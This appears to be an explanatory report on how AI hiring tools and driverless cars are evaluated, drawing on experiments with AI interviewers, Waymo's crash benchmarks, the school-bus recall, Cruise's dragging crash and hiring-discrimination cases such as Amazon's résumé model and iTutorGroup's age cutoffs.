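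The pymetrics records stop at the recommendation, so they can't show whether the tool led to better hires. Some experiments with other tools follow applicants further. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest of these, run with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that was filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent told applicants that it was an AI and followed the same guide as the recruiters. Every applicant also took a standardised test, and human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

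The main comparison in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) covers the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a recruiter or the AI. Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the AI group and 8.70% of the recruiter group, or about one more offer for every 100 applicants. People in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month.

Most of this increase follows from the extra offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be employed after a month. The extra hires therefore did not worsen retention, which suggests that the interviews helped recruiters find suitable people they would otherwise have missed. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive.

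Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that about 60% of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI's interviews to be worse. In the transcripts, the AI covered the required topics slightly more often than recruiters did (in 42% of interviews, compared with 39%) and drew out more of the kind of answers that had led to offers in human interviews, which may explain why its interviews were not worse. However, the recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted, and part of the increase in offers may reflect how they judged conversations they had not led.

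Technical problems affected 7% of the AI interviews, and 5% of applicants ended theirs because they did not want to talk to an AI. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. In a survey, 3.30% of applicants in the AI group reported discrimination based on gender, compared with 5.98% in the other group. The lower rate is a benefit to applicants, but the survey measured perceived discrimination, so it can't replace a comparison of offer rates for men and women.

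Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the experiment ended. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favourable results. Jabarian cautions that today's voice agents are probably best suited to high-volume jobs with structured interviews. People made every decision, so the experiment supports using AI to gather information about applicants but is not evidence for letting software reject them.

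### Better shortlists, fewer applicants

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, tested an AI interviewer that also graded each applicant's skills. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the interview, and the researchers randomly decided whether recruiters saw the AI's report when choosing a shortlist. A hiring manager who did not know which recruiters had seen the reports then interviewed everyone shortlisted. The manager passed 46% of the candidates shortlisted with the report and 29% of those shortlisted without it.

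The true improvement could be from about 1 to 34 percentage points. A second experiment, in a normal hiring process, found a similar improvement of 20 points, but it had so few finalists that chance could explain the result. Two members of the team also work for micro1, which makes the AI interviewer. The hiring managers did not know what the AI reports said, which is a good safeguard against bias in their decisions, but passing an interview is only a proxy for doing the job well.

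The report may have helped by checking what people had written on their résumés. In the second experiment, about 21% of people who completed the interview had listed a required skill that the AI found no sign of. An independent expert who reviewed 60 recorded interviews agreed with the AI on 96.1% of such judgments.

But about three quarters of the people the company invited never completed the interview, which took 30 to 40 minutes. For the four jobs in the first experiment, applicants spent between 550 and 740 hours talking to the AI. When recruiters had to conduct interviews themselves, they had a reason to invite only people with a real chance of being hired. An AI interview costs so little that the employer can invite everyone.

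*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) measured how many people such a requirement deters. The study randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs to different kinds of interview or to no interview. Asking people to record answers to set questions cut the share who continued by 45 percentage points, to about 40%. A live online interview with a person cut it by 17 points. The recorded interview also deterred many of the best-qualified applicants, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete it.

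A bias audit would miss this effect if the employer's records began with completed interviews. If about 42% of men and 37% of women complete the interview, the impact ratio is already about 0.88 before the tool scores anyone.

Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool separately assessed 1,019 completed interviews. The AI gave women and underrepresented racial minorities higher scores than the recruiters did, and the share of women on its shortlists was over 10 percentage points higher. An employer could therefore lose women at the interview stage and make up part of that loss through the scoring, so it needs to count applicants from the first invitation onwards.

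Avery and colleagues also looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn a year later. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found work and how senior they were. This is some of the best evidence that an AI assessment can measure something useful, but getting a job isn't the same as doing it well. The scores may also have affected who got the jobs, because most Fortune 100 companies use the tool and later employers may have screened the same people with it.

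An employer can avoid this problem by testing the tool on its own vacancies. Bana advises companies to let a random subset of applicants past the screen, see how they do, and repeat this regularly because jobs change. The interviewers should not know whom the tool rejected. If they would pass 30% of the people the tool recommends and 15% of those it rejects, the employer would need to interview about 120 from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible for a position with 2,400 applicants but not for one with 50.

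## What crash records of driverless cars in service show

US companies have had to report their automated vehicles' crashes to the federal government since 2021, whereas most of a hiring tool's mistakes go unrecorded. Waymo's driverless taxis have now driven far enough for researchers to compare their crash rate with a human benchmark, the human crash rate on similar roads. The result depends heavily on how researchers build that benchmark.

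### Building a human benchmark

Companies file the crash reports under an NHTSA rule called the Standing General Order, which covers crashes in which the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. Until June 2025, they had to report almost any contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions a report about a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers rarely report such incidents, and they fail to report many serious ones.

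Waymo, which publishes its own comparison, deals with this partly by choosing outcomes that both kinds of record capture fairly well, such as serious injuries and airbag deployments. It also corrects the human rate for crashes with any injury. NHTSA estimates that 32% of these crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. It doesn't correct the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so those are probably a little too low, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

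The crash rates being compared must also use the same unit. In 2022, vehicles in the US drove 3.2 trillion miles, and police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company counts each crash that one of its own vehicles is in, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Compared with the first, a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers would look almost twice as bad.

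Researchers also have to compare driverless cars with people driving on similar roads. Waymo takes human crashes and mileage from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Suppose people have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average for the city is 2.8. If a taxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, its human benchmark should be 4.8. A fleet with three crashes per million miles would look slightly worse than human drivers against the city average, but 38% better against the weighted benchmark.

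### Waymo's results by crash type

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025. Waymo conducted the study, which appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than the human benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle were also significantly less frequent. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent, although a study of this size could miss an increase in a rare type.

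Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars were in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the benchmark predicts, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The second figure means about 182 crashes instead of 1,023. These are the main types:

| Crash type | Injury crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's injury crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
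| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Side contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes fell the least, probably because a car can do little to stop another driver from hitting it from behind. They now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

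The 95% figure is based on only about three serious crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo identifies serious injuries from police reports and labels a crash "unknown" if it can't get the report in time, so the count may be slightly low. If Waymo had missed three serious crashes, the reduction would still be about 90%.

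### How much the benchmark matters

Teoh and colleagues calculated human crash rates for the same cities without weighting them by where Waymo drives. Dividing their injury rates by 0.68 gives a rough idea of what the weighting does. All figures are vehicles in injury crashes per million miles:

| City | Human rate for the whole urban area, corrected for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's own rate |
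|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2.00 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 2.57 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 2.12 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.88 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

The two benchmarks almost agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than three times as high as the other. Much of that difference is probably justified, because the urban area includes Oakland and quieter suburbs, while Waymo has driven mostly in the dense city. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo's benchmark predicts, so the difference there affects the overall result. With the lower San Francisco figure, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 71%, instead of 82%.

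### The insurance institute's check

Teoh and colleagues' study is also a check from outside the company. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, paid for it. Two of the three researchers had worked with Waymo staff on a checklist of good practice for such comparisons, but the analysis is the team's own.

Researchers read the companies' descriptions of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. They removed incidents that were not on public roads, were not really crashes or happened under manual driving, which left 736. They judged that people would have reported, or might have reported, 159 of these, or 22%.

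Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. The result depends heavily on the sorting. If the researchers had counted all 372 of Waymo's driverless crashes in the sample, its rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, 83% higher than the human rate.

In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo cars hit another car from behind twice and were hit from behind 13 times. Their rate of hitting another car from behind was 91% below the human rate. Their rate of being hit from behind was also lower, by 40%, but that difference could be due to chance.

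The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 3% more in Austin. The Austin figure compares two crashes with an expected 1.9, which is too few to draw a conclusion from yet. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the weaker result in San Francisco may reflect inconsistent police reporting. The researchers' benchmark, which covers the whole urban area, may also understate how often human drivers crash there.

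Sorting the crashes requires judgment, because the companies write the descriptions and many are vague. A different set of sorting rules, described below, classed 26.8% of the crashes as reportable instead of 21.6%. If the same increase applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, its rate would still be about 61% below the human rate.

### Insurance claims

Insurance records don't depend on crashes being reported to the police, though not everyone who could make a claim does. Staff of Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re wrote a study of liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Its baseline for human drivers came from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes the companies' arrangement as a "non-paid partnership".

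Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, reports nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims. These counts are 88% and 92% below the human baseline, which implies that human drivers would have had about 75 property damage claims and 25 injury claims. Because there were only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%.

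The study also compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment. Waymo (2024) reports that its claim rates were still 86% lower for property damage and 90% lower for injuries, so newer vehicles explain little of its advantage. Liability claims also reflect who was responsible for a crash, which crash counts do not, because a driver who is hit while waiting at a red light would not usually face a claim.

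The trade association NAMIC says insurers still need credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before they can price automated miles differently from human ones (Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). Insurance costs depend on more than safety, since a car that rarely crashes could still be expensive to insure if every scrape damages a costly sensor.

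### Comparing crash types without mileage

All these studies require data on how far the cars have driven, which limits them to Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) doesn't need mileage because it measures the share of crashes that belongs to each type. Jang used a language model to sort companies' crash descriptions into the categories of a national sample of police-reported crashes, then compared the two sets for 2021 to 2024.

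Two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang used. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the driverless share was between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, it was between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share. Both results are consistent with Waymo's figures for intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

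The share of crashes of each type can't show which cars are safer. Suppose human drivers have one single-vehicle crash and nine others per million miles, while an automated fleet has one and 19. Single-vehicle crashes make up 10% of the human total and only 5% of the fleet's, but the fleet crashes twice as often. The study also provides little evidence about Waymo's competitors, although it includes them, because Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes under Jang's broader definition and 99.8% under the narrower one.

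The study is more useful for the problems it found in the federal data. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, and in 159 the other vehicle was. Companies often tow an automated car with slight damage because it can't resume driving itself, so the towing figures can make these cars' crashes look more severe than they were. The companies' wording also led to errors by the language model. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way from the companies' descriptions. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points, not the descriptions, to determine which vehicle hit the other.

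### Objections to Waymo's record

Waymo supplies much of the evidence about its own cars, but it says outsiders can reproduce its results. It publishes its mileage, the federal report number of each crash it counts, and the figures behind its local adjustments. The law also requires Waymo to report the crashes, and NHTSA can investigate if it suspects that some are missing. The mileage is harder to check, but if Waymo had driven a fifth fewer miles than it says, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 78%.

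A second objection is that many of the cars are empty, so fewer people are there to be hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that the Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 driverless crashes. Of those 31, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with people aboard. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash causes an injury. But Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle were also 82% below the benchmark. Empty cars therefore can't account for most of Waymo's advantage.

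Empty trips could still add to traffic. If Waymo's injury rate is 82% lower than human drivers', its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replace before injury crashes increased. But a trip that someone would otherwise have made by train replaces no human driving, so it adds some risk.

The record also covers limited conditions. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where it has driven relatively little, and its current cities get no appreciable snow. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. This may bias the comparison against Waymo, since human crash rates are generally higher late at night. About 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes, but without mileage by time of day, these figures don't show that its cars drive worse at night.

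A driverless car can also do better than the average human driver and still drive worse than a careful person. Waymo says it uses the average because it wants to measure the cars' effect on existing traffic, and because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Those are fair reasons, but both Waymo and Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that beating the average doesn't settle whether the cars are safe enough.

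Deaths are still too rare to compare driverless cars with human drivers. At NHTSA's national rate for 2025, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury figures but doesn't yet publish a separate comparison of deaths, because it has driven too few miles to detect a difference.

### Software changes and uncounted harms

Waymo's totals combine many versions of its software. In a pricing study, Jang treats each release as a sudden change in risk and warns that software trained mainly in Phoenix might do worse in the denser streets of San Francisco. Waymo replies that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part, and that most of the miles are recent, with about 79% driven after January 2025. The results have also stayed steady as the service has grown. Waymo (2026) reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes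 in June, using data that ended in March and covered about 50 million fewer miles.

But a faulty software update can cause crashes without noticeably changing the average. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. If an update doubled their injury crash rate for two weeks before engineers withdrew it, it would cause about five extra injury crashes, and the overall reduction would still round to 82%.

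If a Waymo car stops abruptly and two other vehicles collide while avoiding it, the company may have to report the crash to NHTSA, but it leaves the crash out of its comparison because police databases don't count vehicles that were never touched. This keeps the two sets of figures consistent, but it also excludes a kind of harm that an unusual driving style might cause.

Other failures involve no crash. Waymo suspended its Atlanta service when its cars had trouble in floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Its cars also illegally passed stopped school buses, which led to a recall, but this would affect the crash figures only if a car hit someone. A car that blocks an ambulance could contribute to a death without appearing in the crash figures.

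### Cruise, Zoox and Tesla

Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for most companies. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, GM's former robotaxi company, and ten for Zoox, including those with a safety driver. Without mileage, these counts don't show how safe either company's cars were.

California's records allow a limited comparison of Cruise with Waymo. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that Cruise's driverless cars had a higher crash rate in San Francisco than Waymo's. Waymo had reported about a million driverless test miles and Cruise about three quarters of a million, including commercial service. Two companies with driverless cars in the same city could therefore have quite different crash records, but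 the counts included minor contacts, so they don't show that Cruise's cars hurt more people.

Much less is known about Tesla, whose robotaxi service began after the period that the IIHS and Jang comparisons cover. Electrek counted eight crashes in Tesla's monitored cars, but this count is hard to compare with other companies' earlier data because in June 2025 NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting a crash.

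Drivers in the Austin area are involved in 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles on ordinary roads. At that rate, an average driver would have about a 27% chance of matching Tesla's first 380,000 unsupervised miles without a police-reported crash. The national rate per mile would overstate this chance, at 49%. Over the million miles that Tesla had reached by September, the chance falls to 3%, so a full list of its unsupervised crashes over those miles would be informative. Tesla would need about 2.1 million miles without an injury crash to show that its cars are no worse than human drivers on such crashes, based on the uncorrected Austin rate of 1.44 per million miles.

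Better federal reports would make such comparisons routine. According to Teoh and colleagues, nearly all the crash descriptions had some text blacked out, and a few were blacked out completely. The reports also omit whether the automation was still driving at impact, and whether a remote worker was steering the car or only giving it advice. The researchers want companies to report miles every month for each location, and want NHTSA to ban complete redaction. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). California now requires regular mileage reports, but that requirement doesn't cover Tesla's driverless service in Austin.

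### Evidence that came after launch

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of 2022, its cars had driven less than a million miles without a human driver. Waymo's current benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a company needs about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that its cars are no worse than human drivers. Waymo's fleet didn't reach that distance until 2024. By the end of June 2026, it had almost reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated are needed to show the same for deaths, but the software had changed during those miles and the public had already been exposed to the risk.

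Waymo's later record supports the judgment it made before launch, based on simulation, track tests and supervised driving. The record doesn't show that another company using the same kinds of test would get the same result. Even for Waymo, good results in five areas are only partial evidence of how its cars will perform in the next city.

A low crash rate also cannot rule out a specific dangerous fault. Suppose Waymo's software had a flaw that caused one serious injury every 100 million miles, always in the same situation. Waymo's serious-injury rate would nearly double but still be about 90% below the human benchmark. Engineers would be more likely to find the flaw by investigating each crash than by waiting for the average to change.

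## Recalls, crashes and lawsuits case by case

A single failure can prove that a company's tests missed something, and it often points to the test that would have found it. It can't show how common such faults are, because nobody counts all the times the same car stopped correctly or the same hiring tool scored people fairly, and because most failures become public only through a camera, an injury, a leak or a lawsuit.

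### Waymo and school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Compliance with traffic law is one of Waymo's twelve criteria for releasing new software, so the software it released on 20 August 2025 should have passed some check of its compliance. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed that December, describes what went wrong.

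Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August software release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After this change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software, which reaches most of its cars by mid-September |
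| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring records the first known event, in which a car slows to 5 mph and then drives on |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a repair on all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin after a remote worker gives it a wrong answer |
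| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the repair was adequate |

Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first event, but outsiders made the problem public. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) explains that the agency acted on a media report of a car that drove around a stopped bus near children getting off. In Austin, the evidence came from cameras the school district had fitted to all 519 of its buses. The repair reached the last car eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time, according to NHTSA, so it covered roughly 16 million miles in those eight weeks.

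A simple simulation could have caught the fault. For every release, engineers would simulate a stopped school bus with traffic waiting behind it, and fail any car that moves before the stop arm folds away. A test that checked only for collisions would have missed the problem, since Waymo reports that none occurred.

### Testing the repair

A repair is a new version of the software, so testing it is also pre-deployment testing. Waymo reported "successful validation" of this repair before installing it. But a 20 November letter from the school district Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), records 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five happened after Waymo told the district on 5 November that software updates were in place, including one while a student was still in the road.

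Some of the cars in those five violations may still have been running the old software, so they don't prove that the repair failed. Later violations are stronger evidence. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports a total of 24 by mid-January, five more than in the letter. If the eight weeks after the letter included about five weeks of school, the rate fell from 1.5 violations a week to about one. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, there would be a 24% chance of seeing five or fewer violations in that time.

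In early December, the district lent Waymo seven school buses and a parking lot for a four-hour session with two of the company's cars. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said two or three more violations followed. Such a session is too short to show that a repair works. If each car met a bus every five minutes, the session would include 96 encounters. Cars that wrongly passed one bus in 100 would still have a 38% chance of making no mistakes. To show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without an error, which is practical only in simulation. A parking lot also lacks the moving traffic that helped cause the original fault.

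The violation on 12 January had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

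Waymo could have found this fault by sending its remote staff recorded scenes of school buses and counting their wrong answers. Rerunning the driving software in simulation wouldn't have found it, because the software had correctly stopped the car. Waymo could also have programmed the car to stay stopped whenever its sensors detected an extended stop arm, whatever the remote worker said.

The recall may also have described the problem too narrowly. Philip Koopman, the engineer behind the UL 4600 safety standard, objects that many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed (Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*). Those videos don't obviously fit Waymo's explanation that its cars stopped and then moved off too soon. A company that tests a repair only against its own diagnosis can pass the test and miss other causes. It is safer to replay every recorded violation on the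 new software, including those that don't fit the diagnosis.

### The federal query of November 2026

NHTSA's new query, RQ26006, covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the filing, in which the agency says it identified "a large number of reported incidents", "a majority" of them after 17 November 2025. NHTSA will assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. A query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the repair failed.

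NHTSA keeps the total confidential, which makes "a majority" hard to interpret. The original fault was widespread for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and the following year had about 35 weeks of school. If the agency's count covers that whole year and the fleet stayed the same size, most incidents would have come after the repair even if the weekly rate had fallen by almost three quarters.

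Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March". If that is right, it is fairly good evidence of progress in Austin, where every bus has a camera and police issue fines, but weaker evidence about places where nobody films the cars. It also makes the first repair seem less effective. If the incidents themselves stopped in March, most of them happened either before the repair or in the 12 or so weeks of school after it, with more after it than before. The weekly rate could therefore have fallen by only about a quarter after the repair, and later changes must account for most of the improvement.

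NHTSA also asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. With that figure, the agency could calculate a failure rate and compare it with that of human drivers, who commit just over 7,000 recorded violations a year involving Austin's school buses. Koopman attempts a comparison without that figure, setting Waymo's 24 violations from about 200 cars in the city, or 12%, against roughly 1% for human drivers. But a taxi may cover five times as many miles as a private car, in which case Waymo's rate per mile would be two or three times the human rate. Koopman's comparison of repeat violations is more damaging to Waymo, because an Austin police chief said that about 98% of drivers who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second.

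The school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at the start and end of the school day until the problem was solved. Waymo refused, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports. It defended its performance partly by citing its low rate of pedestrian injuries. That record is relevant to whether the whole service should continue, but not to the district's narrower request. Waymo could have treated stopped school buses as outside the cars' operational design domain, as Koopman recommends, and kept most of its service running while it tested the repair.

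### Cruise in San Francisco

By October 2023, GM's robotaxi company Cruise had state permits to carry paying passengers around San Francisco in driverless cars. Cruise had designed the cars to pull over after some kinds of collision so that they would not block traffic.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to about 7 mph, and seriously injured her.

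The public learned of the crash at once but not of the dragging. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next morning but did not mention it aloud. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had meant to rely on the video to show the dragging, although a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing all of it. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine over its reporting. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

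Many scenario tests end at the first contact because a collision counts as a failure. To find the defect in Cruise's car, engineers would have had to continue the simulation after the impact, with a person under the car, and check what the car did next. They could have repeated this on a track with a dummy. The exact sequence was unusual, but it is easy to foresee that a car might hit someone and lose sight of them. An attentive human driver would have known that someone had been hit and kept the car still.

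Road testing was very unlikely to reveal the fault. In its recall of 950 cars, Cruise estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, the company would have needed to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without such a crash to rule out a fault that common. The incomplete reports did a different kind of harm, because regulators that rely on a company's account of its crashes can't correct a gap in its testing if the company leaves out the details that would reveal it.

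### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) adds that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo reported the crash to the agency the same day.

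Waymo defended the car with the same kind of comparison it uses before a release. It said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (Education Week (2026)). A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph, so the lower speed could have spared the child a much worse injury.

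The comparison seems to assume that the human driver starts at the same speed as the car. With hard braking on a dry road, slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes about 3.6 metres, and slowing to 14 mph takes about 1.3 metres. The 2.3-metre gap corresponds to a human starting to brake about 0.3 seconds later, which is a believable difference in reaction time.

But a careful driver might have slowed down before the child appeared. At 12 mph, the same braking from the same point would have stopped the Waymo in about 2 metres, with more than a metre to spare. A human with slower reactions would probably have stopped in time too, because a slower car also covers less ground before the driver brakes.

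NHTSA is therefore investigating whether the car showed "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, and not only how fast it reacted. Waymo may be right that its car reacted better than a person would have, but the car may still have been going too fast for the street. The public version of Waymo's response includes NHTSA's questions but not the company's answers, so outsiders can't check Waymo's model or its rules for school zones.

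A suitable test would score the car's speed before any child is visible. Engineers could simulate a school street where parked cars hide the pavement, and require the car to drive slowly enough to stop for a child who runs out at any point. They would need to choose how fast the child runs and how much traffic delay to accept, because a car that could stop for a child in every possible case would hardly move.

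### Amazon's résumé model

Amazon began building an experimental tool in 2014 that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Reuters described the project in 2018 after interviewing people who knew about it. Amazon trained the models on résumés submitted to the company over the previous ten years, most of them from men. By 2015, it had found that the tool's ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The software marked down résumés that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two all-women's colleges.

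Amazon's engineers edited the software to ignore those terms, but couldn't be sure it wouldn't find other ways to sort men from women. The company disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but Reuters' sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations without relying on them alone.

Testing before wide use worked in Amazon's case, at least well enough to stop the project. A tester could expose the fault Amazon described with a matched-application experiment, submitting each résumé twice, once with "women's chess club" and once with "chess club", and comparing the star ratings. The same experiment could confirm that a correction for one phrase worked, but the tester would miss any other detail that indicated gender if they hadn't thought to change it. To look for such details, Amazon could also have compared the ratings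 of men and women with similar qualifications.

The public learned about this model only because people talked to a reporter. Other companies may have found similar faults and fixed them or abandoned the tools without telling anyone. Known cases are therefore weak evidence of how often testing succeeds.

### iTutorGroup's age limits

iTutorGroup hired people in the US to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC, which sued in 2022, the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The EEOC said this excluded more than 200 qualified applicants. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000, or about $1,800 for each of 200 people.

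One applicant exposed the rule by accidentally running a matched-application experiment. After the software rejected her, she applied again with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview. A fixed cutoff always gives the same result, so one pair of applications on either side of it is enough to reveal it. Detecting the small gaps in how language models treat applicants can take about 1,000 pairs.

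The software used an ordinary rule, not machine learning, so the case is not evidence about whether AI models discriminate by age, but it does show that an audit can fail to check for the simplest faults. New York City's audit leaves out age, and an overall comparison of men and women might not have revealed the cutoffs either. If 3% of women and 2% of men were over their limits, the rule would reduce the impact ratio for women by only about 1%. A test that would reveal the cutoffs costs almost nothing, but a company that chose them on purpose has no reason to run it, so an outside auditor or regulator would have to.

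### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the hiring software company Workday in 2023. Mobley says employers that used its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Workday denies that they do, and said in a statement quoted in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) that its technology considers only job qualifications and that it tests its products rigorously.

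Even if the first part of that statement is true, the tools could cause adverse impact by marking applicants down for an old graduation date or a gap in employment. Workday could use its testing to answer the allegation, but only if the tests covered those effects in the jobs and with the settings that employers used.

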